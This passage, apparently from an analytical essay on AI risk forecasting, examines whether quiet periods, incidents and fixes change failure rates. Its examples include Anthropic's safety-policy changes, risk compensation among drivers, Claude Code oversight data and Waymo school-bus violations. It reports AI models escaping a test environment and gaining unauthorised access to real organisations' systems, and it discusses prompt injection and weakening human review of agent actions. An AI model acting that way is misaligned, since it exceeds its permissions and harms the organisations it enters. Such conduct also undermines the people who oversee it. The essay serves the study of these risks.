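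This is the strongest evidence that quiet leads to failure, but it is still a correlation, and something else, such as low interest rates, could both calm share prices and encourage borrowing. The calm also has to be long, and a bank that lends too much affects other banks in ways that a careless mine or drug company does not affect its competitors. The results support assuming in AI forecasts that quiet periods raise the risk of failure, but they do not show how quickly AI companies' caution would fade.

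### Does a lack of attacks make AI companies complacent?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies in a December 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of AI models as reliable even though the models do not consistently follow instructions. The danger is greater when an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads (prompt injection). Companies increasingly let such output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or stop having people check. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

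Researchers could test this argument with records of how often people check AI output and how that changes over time. Without such records, it rests on the analogy with NASA. The AI case could be worse than the shuttle in one respect, because engineers could see damage on the O-rings that came back, but an attack that nobody has tried leaves nothing to inspect. Attackers can also start at any time, perhaps when AI agents control enough money to be worth the effort.

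A quiet record may also mean that nobody has looked for incidents. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, then searched the records of its own security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Before the search, anybody relying on Anthropic's list of known incidents would have thought these tests safer than they were.

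### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The clearest case of an AI developer loosening a safety commitment is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped this commitment in February 2026.

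Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. For instance, they passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate was opposed to regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had described as "currently not possible".

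The company still kept a list of safeguards it planned to adopt whatever others did. It also promised public safety goals, risk reports every three to six months and, in some circumstances, outside reviews of these reports. But it described the goals as targets rather than hard commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

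Competition was prominent among the stated reasons, which did not include calm or the lack of a disaster. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition" and reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

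A company's explanation is limited evidence, since few companies would admit to having become complacent. The lack of a disaster may also have influenced Anthropic's decision indirectly, by contributing to the lack of regulation. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help. Governments might have acted sooner after a disaster, as Congress did after the mine explosions.

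The incidents of July 2026 offer a rough test of whether calm or competition was the main reason for dropping the commitment. If it was calm, we would expect the commitment to return after the incidents. If it was competition, we would expect temporary measures and calls for rules that bind everyone.

The response was closer to what we would expect from competing companies. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face breach the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also called for a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the whole industry's pace. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026),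 a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

Still, competition did not stop either company from slowing down on its own. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed. A pause that depends on the mood after an incident is harder to forecast than a standing rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, welcomed the pauses but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

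Anthropic's other decisions in 2026 don't follow a simple pattern of caution after incidents and relaxation in between:

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic's decision | Relation to incidents |
|---|---|---|
| February | Dropped its commitment to pause | Gave reasons unrelated to its incident record |
| April | Began moving about 150 product engineers to security work | Started three months before the July disclosures |
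| By the end of August | Paused some training for several weeks | Followed the incidents |
| November | Delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks | Said that no incident was the cause |

### Caution without a new incident

The November delay is the strongest counterexample to the idea that developers act only after something goes wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January so that it had time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of the files that contain the model. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

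The July incidents may still have contributed to the November delay, even though no new incident triggered it. Two months before the delay, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and there had been the Hugging Face incident, which he argued every leading AI company should treat as if it had happened to them. A four-month lag would not be unusual, since most of the coal industry's response to a disaster came in the second year.

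Amodei also read the incident differently from the participants in the near-miss experiments. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei was not reassured. The essay's warning was that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer that reasons this way can become more cautious before a serious failure and stay cautious in quiet periods.

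*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the choices of developers and governments change the size of the risk, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Developers can make these choices in response to past incidents or to what they expect from the next AI model. A forecasting model in which only past incidents change the failure rate would omit precautions based on those expectations.

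The delay may have little practical effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is this small mainly because the delay does not stop Anthropic's other research and development.

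The group expects more from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before the company uses a new model for research on more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. The group estimates that if the wait lasted throughout the period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

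These estimates cover when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how often models fail. Six weeks of security work could make the next model less likely to cause an incident, even if that model arrives almost on schedule. To measure that benefit, an analyst would need to compare incidents per unit of use, or results on the same safety tests, with and without the extra work.

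## Do people take more risk when they feel protected?

If users feel safer after security work on an AI model and take more risks, the failure rate falls by less than expected. Researchers have studied this behaviour, called risk compensation, mainly on the roads. Drivers often offset part of the benefit of a safety improvement by taking more risk, but seldom all of it, and they offset a much larger share with better brakes than with seat belts. Evidence about AI users is newer and less direct. People supervise a coding agent differently as they gain experience with it, but it is unclear whether they supervise it less well.

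### Peltzman's model and Wilde's target

*An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) traces the idea to work by Lave and Weber in 1970. Its everyday examples include people leaving childproof caps off medicine bottles and paying less attention to infants in bath seats meant to prevent drowning.

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that people take more risk when they feel protected. He studied US rules, dating from 1966, that required seat belts and other safety devices in cars. In his model, drivers choose how intensively to drive. Risky driving gives them more time to earn money but makes a crash more likely. When a seat belt reduces the harm from a crash, drivers have less reason to avoid risky driving, so they do more of it. Robertson (1977) summarises and disputes this model in *A critical analysis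 of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*.

A simplified version in which drivers choose only their speed shows the trade-off. Suppose a driver making a trip at speed v loses a/v in time and cLv² in expected harm, where cv² is the chance of a crash, L is the harm to the driver in an average crash, and a and c are constants. The driver minimizes the total loss by choosing v so that v³ = a/(2cL). If seat belts reduce L by 20%, the driver goes 7.7% faster and has 16% more crashes. The driver's own expected harm falls by 7% instead of 20%. Pedestrians get no protection from the belt and face more crashes.

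Peltzman reported a similar pattern in the US death statistics. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the mandated safety devices, but he estimated that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. The devices seemed to save some people inside cars, while more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that drivers have a target level of risk and adjust their driving until they return to it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, describe this theory, known as risk homeostasis, as an extreme form of Peltzman's argument.

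In Peltzman's theory, drivers weigh safety against time, so they may offset a small or large part of a safety improvement, depending on what they gain from speed. Wilde's theory is that drivers offset the whole improvement, so better cars and roads can't lower the risk per hour of driving for long. Under this theory, a lasting reduction requires a change in how much risk people want to take.

### Measuring the offset

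Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, measures the response with one number, the feedback parameter f:

actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

The expected change is the reduction in harm that engineers predict if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose the invoice company expects a fix to cut its agent's failures by 20%. Without the fix, the company would have four incidents per million invoices, or 12 among next year's 3 million.

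| f | How users respond | Actual change in failures | Incidents next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | They behave as before | 20% fewer | 9.6 |
| −0.5 | They use up half the gain | 10% fewer | 10.8 |
| −1 | They use up the whole gain | None | 12 |
| −1.5 | They add more risk than the fix removed | 10% more | 13.2 |

Peltzman's estimate for the US rules corresponds to an f of about −1, and Wilde's theory predicts −1 for every safety measure that leaves the target unchanged. In the simplified speed model above, f is about −0.64 for the driver. But f can also be positive. Fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that crashes happen, and an f of 0.2 would turn an expected 20% cut into a 24% cut.

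The value of f also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Suppose the company's phone-call rule cuts the number of frauds from ten to eight, exactly as expected, but customers feel safe enough to raise their payment limits. If the average loss rises from $4,000 to $6,000, the total loss rises from $40,000 to $48,000. Then f is 0 for the number of incidents but −2 for the money lost. Customers might also give the agent more invoices in response. The failure rate per invoice could then fall by the full 20% while total incidents rise.

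Evans avoids the term "risk compensation" because f measures only how much the result differed from the expectation. It doesn't show that people took more risk because they felt safer, since the engineers may have expected too much.

### Did US drivers cancel out the safety rules?

Peltzman's critics first attacked his statistics. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, an exchange between Joksch and Peltzman (1976), Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations for deaths over time and found them unstable. This matters because Peltzman had used them to predict how many people would have died without the rules. Peltzman's comparisons between places also conflicted with the results over time on important factors. Joksch built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily such models mislead.

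Robertson objected to how Peltzman grouped the deaths. Deaths outside cars included those of motorcyclists, whose numbers can rise for reasons unrelated to how people drive cars. After adjusting the model to account for cars and motorcycles, Robertson found that the rules had reduced deaths and saw no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars.

*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) reached a position between the two. Its estimates, also based on changes over time, showed some offsetting behaviour, but the devices' engineering benefits were much larger. In Evans's formula, f was negative but well above −1.

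Peltzman later conceded much of the criticism of his method. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it. But he stood by the theory, and said critics accept that people respond to safety measures and argue only about how much.

This is true of Crandall and Graham, but Evans doubts that drivers could have responded much to most of the 1966 rules, because few drivers noticed changes such as stronger doors.

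The long-run record is a much bigger problem for Wilde's theory. US road deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. To keep their risk per hour constant, drivers in 1988 would have had to drive more than ten times as fast as drivers in 1921. Wilde's supporters could reply that people now want less risk than they did. But if the target level of risk can change whenever the death rate does, no death rate could count against the theory. Evans accuses the theory's supporters of retreating to untestable claims.

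### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws provide a better test than the 1966 rules because US states adopted them at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. Cohen and Einav used data on belt use and road deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Belts don't protect these people, so more of them should die if belts make drivers careless.

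People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison would misleadingly link belt use to more deaths even if belts changed nobody's driving. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by studying the changes in belt use that seat-belt laws produced. A law that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. A weaker law, which let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, raised it by about 11.

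Cohen and Einav found that higher seat belt use significantly reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them. They reproduced some earlier findings of risk compensation when they ignored people's tendency to buckle up in dangerous conditions, but these findings disappeared once they corrected for it.

They could have missed a small rise in deaths among people outside cars, but it would be much smaller than the number of lives belts save. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so a 5% rise would mean 250 more deaths. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. That estimate is for people inside cars and already accounts for any extra crashes their drivers have.

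However, the US government had expected the same increase in belt use to save 5,536 lives a year. If we treat this figure as the expected change, f is between about −0.73 and −0.46. The kind of driver who obeys the law explains this better than a large behavioural response does. Cautious people are more likely to obey, so the drivers who start wearing belts because of the law were already less likely to crash, and the belts save fewer lives than the government expected. After allowing for this, Evans found that actual and expected reductions agreed well, and put f for compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2.

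Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended it to 2019. The stronger laws were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths inside cars. In one of their models, the reduction grew from about 5% in the year a law took effect to nearly 9% after four or more years. If drivers had grown careless as they got used to their belts, the reduction should have shrunk.

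Their main models again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four models showed a significant rise in these deaths after states replaced a weaker law with a stronger one. The same change had no clear effect on deaths inside cars. These results are consistent with a large offset, so the question isn't completely settled. But pedestrian deaths may have risen in the larger states for other reasons, and the unweighted models don't show the rise.

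Some drivers do take more risks when they wear a seat belt. *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a safety researcher's article in ISHN, describes a Dutch experiment in which people who habitually refused to wear belts put them on at the experimenter's request. They drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they had without belts. By contrast, Evans cites a test-track study in which putting on or taking off a belt made no consistent difference to speed. Committed refusers may be unusual, and a belt law also affects many people who had never got into the habit of wearing one.

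### Brakes, crossings and racing cars

Drivers respond much more to improvements they can feel while driving. In one experiment by Evans and a colleague, drivers waited at a junction and decided when it was too late to cross in front of an approaching car. The researchers could switch the waiting car between strong and weak acceleration. Strong acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They used up about three-quarters of the gain, which makes f about −0.74.

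In the best test on real roads, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car remains easier to control. One researcher had predicted from past crashes that fitting these brakes to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. In the test, the brakes made some types of crash rarer and others more common, and the total did not change. Drivers with the brakes seemed to take less care on snow and ice.

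Measured by the number of crashes, f was about −1. But the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm. Because assignment was random, the result can't come from reckless drivers choosing cars with better brakes. Such choices could explain why cars with anti-lock brakes had more crashes than similar cars without them in German insurance data.

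A safety measure can even make people less safe. In a five-year study of 400 painted pedestrian crossings and 400 unpainted ones, drivers hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the number hit per user was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe although drivers were no more careful, which would put f below −1.

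Racing drivers gain more from risk than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

The Formula One drivers responded even more strongly to changes in their chance of surviving a crash. Seat belts also make crashes more survivable but hardly affect how people drive, probably because ordinary drivers rarely think about dying, whereas racing drivers have to. Evans reports that drivers in the Indianapolis 500 had a death rate per mile about 1,400 times that of ordinary drivers. He expects anybody would drive more carefully with a load of dynamite set to explode in the slightest collision.

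### When do people use up the gain?

These cases suggest that a large offset requires people to notice the protection, be free to change their behaviour, and gain something by taking more risk. Taxi drivers with better brakes meet all three conditions because they can feel the brakes work, choose how fast to take a corner, and finish more trips by driving faster.

The first condition, that people notice the safety change, has the most support. Evans found no case in which a change that road users couldn't see produced a measurable response. Noticing a change is not enough to produce a response, though, since drivers notice seat belts. Unlike better brakes, a belt doesn't change how the car handles, and most trips give a driver no sign that it makes any difference.

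People can also take more care when they feel less safe. Road deaths fell substantially when Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, presumably because everyone was paying attention. Officials had expected more deaths in the short term.

The second condition may explain why some experiments support Wilde and most road statistics don't. Hoyes argues in *Risk homeostasis theory* that people can't return to their old level of risk if nothing they do could offset the change. When participants in a driving simulator could offset it, some aspects of their driving more than did so. But a crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants may accept risks there that they would avoid on a road.

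Evidence that cyclists take more risk when wearing helmets is mixed, even though they notice the helmet and are free to ride faster. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews earlier studies, one of which found no effect of helmets on cyclists' speed. In another, men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. An analysis of many studies found that helmets reduced injuries, with little sign of harmful side effects.

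Risk-taking can also grow gradually. Evans describes a theory by the psychologist Heikki Summala in which drivers try to keep their perceived risk of a crash at zero. Each time they take a bend without trouble, they conclude that their speed was safe, and next time they go a little faster. Their actual risk rises although they feel as safe as before. Something similar happened at NASA, where uneventful flights made a known problem look acceptable. Summala's remedy is an enforced speed limit, because finding the safe speed by making mistakes is too dangerous.

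For AI products, the three conditions suggest that a fix will keep more of its benefit if customers don't know about it. If the invoice company improves the software that detects fake bank details without telling customers, they have no reason to change their habits. They might become less careful if the company announced that the agent now catches fraud.

### Drivers who supervise a car

Partially automated driving is a closer comparison for AI agents than brakes or seat belts. The car steers and keeps its distance from other traffic, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The driver notices the protection on every trip and can benefit from relying on it, for example by reading a message. The extra risk would then come from distraction, so a study that measured only speed or following distance could miss it.

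Evans felt most at risk of a rear-end collision decades ago, as a passenger in a car whose driver was demonstrating an experimental radar-braking device. One anecdote can't show how often drivers rely too much on such systems.

A fair test would compare how long the same drivers look away from the road with the automation on and off. The roads would need to be similar, because drivers probably use automation mostly on easy roads, where they might look away more even without it. The test would also need to last for weeks, because people may watch a new system closely and stop once it has worked well for a while. More distraction would not necessarily mean more crashes, since the car might handle most of the moments the driver misses.

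### Do experienced users watch an AI agent less?

The most detailed data on how people supervise an AI agent come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. When Anthropic collected the data, the agent by default asked users to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent at any time.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working until it stops.

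One reading is that users stop checking each action because nothing bad happened in their first sessions, just as Summala's drivers take a bend faster each time. Other companies' software that uses Claude provides more evidence for this reading. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If complex tasks are also the most dangerous, the most dangerous work is getting the least human oversight.

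Anthropic prefers the other reading, that experienced users supervise differently and perhaps better. They watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving hundreds of routine steps. This would explain why automatic approval and interruptions rise together, since people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less.

But interruptions are a poor measure of how well people catch danger. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or correct it (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input even if the user is no more watchful.

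Automatic approval could also have risen without users becoming more willing to take risks. New users start with a setting that makes them approve each action, and some may take a while to find the automatic setting they wanted from the start. The study covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and it came out five months after that date, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning than people who tried it and left.

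In *SWE-chat* (2026), a separate collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. Even more often, they waited until the agent had finished and then asked for corrections. They did this often even when the agent was writing all the code. This way of supervising is reasonable for most software, because users can test the result before releasing it, but it doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a database.

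### How much protection did the approvals provide?

Automatic approval makes people much less safe only if they were catching dangerous actions before they turned it on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that they caught few. It reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most requests are harmless and even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them.

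A controlled experiment by Anthropic is more informative. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once per session, replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the first reading, since people paid less attention as requests piled up without trouble. Part of the fall could instead reflect differences between testers, if those who had clicked through the most requests were also the least careful. But even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fading attention explains only a small part of the failure to catch them. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic had a reason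 to stress the weakness of human review, because it was explaining why an automated check would replace most of these requests.

If real users behave like the testers, someone who turns on automatic approval gives up much less protection than you would guess from the number of approvals. A user who watches the agent's work and catches one dangerous action in five would do better than the average tester who had to approve each step. Users do seem to examine some decisions more closely than others. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may have rejected many of those plans out of preference rather than caution.

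Researchers could decide between the two readings by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the sessions of new and experienced users doing similar tasks. If experienced users stop fewer of them in time than new users do, their vigilance has declined. If they stop at least as many, they have found a more efficient way to supervise.

Neither result would show risk compensation in Peltzman's sense, because the users in Anthropic's study changed their habits without getting any new protection. A later product change offers a better test. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in a mode where an automated check reviews the agent's actions, instead of asking the user to approve each one. This change meets all three conditions for a large offset, because users know about the check, can choose which tasks to give the agent, and save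 time by delegating more. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, such as changes to software that customers already use. If those reviews became rarer after August among people doing the same kind of work, users would be offsetting part of the check's benefit, as the Munich taxi drivers did with their brakes.

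## When an AI system fails, does the fix lower the failure rate?

A fix may not fully solve a problem even if users stay just as careful, because it may correct only one of several causes. In the best-documented AI example, Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. After a software update in November 2025, recorded violations per school week in Austin fell by about two-thirds but did not stop. The US regulator is investigating whether the update was adequate.

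### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it near children who were getting off. After media coverage, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an inquiry on October 17. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably already happened.

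The Atlanta case also led Austin's school district to review video from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had reported no violations, but the cameras had recorded them since the first week of classes in August.

Waymo had meanwhile found a cause, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A routine update dated August 20, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, had raised the failure rate by changing how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software includes features that keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, it sometimes wrongly calculated that a waiting car was in a school bus's way, and the car drove on.

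Waymo's engineers identified the error in October and installed a correction on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On November 5, the company wrote to the Austin school district that updates were in place. The district replied on November 20 that it had recorded 19 violations, five of them since Waymo's letter, and demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when school buses run (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025).

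Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, all 19 violations happened by November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the update, so some of the cars may still have been running the old software.

Waymo refused to pause. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations. On December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The district later complained that violations had continued after both the November update and the December recall, but these were the same fix. Every car already had the update, so the recall changed nothing on the road.

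FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports further violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on March 25.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

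### What happened in Austin

Austin's records are unusually useful because the district has had cameras on all its buses since 2024. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by March 9, six more than by mid-November. The later period in the table leaves out about three weeks of holidays.

| Period | School weeks | Violations | Violations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 13 | 19 | 1.5 |
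| November 15, 2025 to March 9, 2026 | About 13 | 6 | 0.5 |

If the violation rate had stayed the same, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 1.5% of the time, so the fix probably helped. But some of the drop could be regression to the mean, because Waymo acted when violations were unusually frequent. The cars may also have met fewer buses in the second period.

The rate may not have fallen to zero because some of the earlier violations had other causes. Waymo linked 12 citations, all between September 25 and November 14, to the error it had corrected. Even if all 12 were in Austin, at least seven of the city's 19 violations had another cause, or Waymo failed to link them to the error. Seven violations in 13 weeks is about 0.5 a week, the same as the rate after the update. These numbers are small, but they are what we would expect if the fix removed one cause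 and didn't affect the others.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, drew a harsher conclusion, telling the Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning". He said that about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Comparing these people with Waymo's fleet is unfair, because one person encounters far fewer school buses in a few months than a whole fleet does. Most people ticketed once would avoid a second ticket even if they had learned nothing from the first.

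There is better evidence that tickets change human drivers' behaviour. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that illegal passes in the district fell from 10,000–12,000 a year before the camera programme to just over 7,000. A district official attributed the fall to fewer repeat offenders.

### Why most incidents could follow a successful fix

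A fix can cut the failure rate even if most incidents happen after it, because the period after the fix may be much longer. Let r be the failure rate after the fix divided by the rate before it. We should expect more incidents after the fix than before it whenever:

r > exposure before ÷ exposure after

The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the correction. About 36 school weeks then passed before NHTSA opened its query. If Waymo's cars met the same number of stopped school buses each week, most incidents would come after the fix if r exceeded 9/36, or 0.25, which means the fix cut the rate by less than 75%. If the cars met twice as many buses a week after the fix, that threshold would be 87.5%.

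NHTSA's statement would be worse for Waymo if the later incidents all happened within a few months. If they ended in March, the later period would contain only about 15 school weeks, and a majority of incidents after the fix would suggest that the rate had fallen by less than 40%.

The number of cars probably matters less than the length of the two periods, because the recall covered 3,067 vehicles and the query covers a similar number, 2,895. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts the second figure at nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns. But the same number of cars could drive more miles or in places with more school buses. In November 2025, Waymo announced plans to expand to Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando.

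Reporting also changed. Austin could review its earlier recordings, so the publicity had less effect on its count, but people elsewhere may have started looking for violations only after the Atlanta case. In January 2026, Los Angeles schools said they had no documented incidents (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That is reassuring only if someone there was recording what cars did around buses. NHTSA's questions to Waymo may also have uncovered later incidents that never led to a ticket.

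Waymo replied to the new query that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". If Austin's rate had stayed at 0.5 a week, we would expect about nine citations there in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. The chance of none would be about one in 10,000. Even at half that rate, the chance would be about 1%.

If Waymo's statement is complete and Austin kept issuing citations as before, something besides the November update must have reduced the violations. Waymo may have fixed other causes, or its cars may have driven less near school buses. Citations are also an incomplete measure, since the first event Waymo linked to the software error, on September 22, did not lead to one.

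### Figures that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. Waymo's chief safety officer told a television station that the company's cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". That total can't be used to calculate a violation rate from Austin's tickets, because it covers the whole country and may include buses whose lights were off.

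Suppose the cars met 10,000 stopped buses before the fix and illegally passed 20, and met 80,000 after it and illegally passed 40. Two-thirds of the violations would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen by 75%, from 2 per thousand encounters to 0.5.

To produce such figures, Waymo would need to search its driving records from both periods in the same way, whether or not anyone complained. It should also separate the results by city and by cause. Collision data can't replace this search, because Waymo reported no collisions from the failures it traced to the error.

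Waymo could also run the old and new software on the same recorded encounters. This would separate the effect of the update from changes in traffic, routes or reporting, but it would not measure how well the whole service works, which also depends on people.

### A human mistake after the software fix

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2026) describes how a person's mistake led to the violation on January 12, 2026. The NTSB investigates transport accidents but has no power to regulate.

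A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children in Austin. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The Waymo car then drove past the bus, as did five cars with human drivers, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

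The November update was meant to stop cars from driving on because they seemed to be blocking a bus. Nothing in the NTSB's preliminary account suggests that this happened here. The car stopped and waited, and it moved only after the assistant gave it a wrong answer. Correcting the old error again would not have prevented the violation. Waymo would need to improve what the assistant can see, how the question is worded, or what the software does when the answer conflicts with the car's own cameras.

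The update may even have made this kind of failure more common. If cars now wait longer at school buses, they may ask for help more often, which gives remote assistants more chances to make a mistake. One case isn't enough to tell whether this happened, but Waymo could check by comparing how often its cars asked for help at school buses, and how often the answers were wrong, before and after November.

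### Withdrawing a sycophantic model

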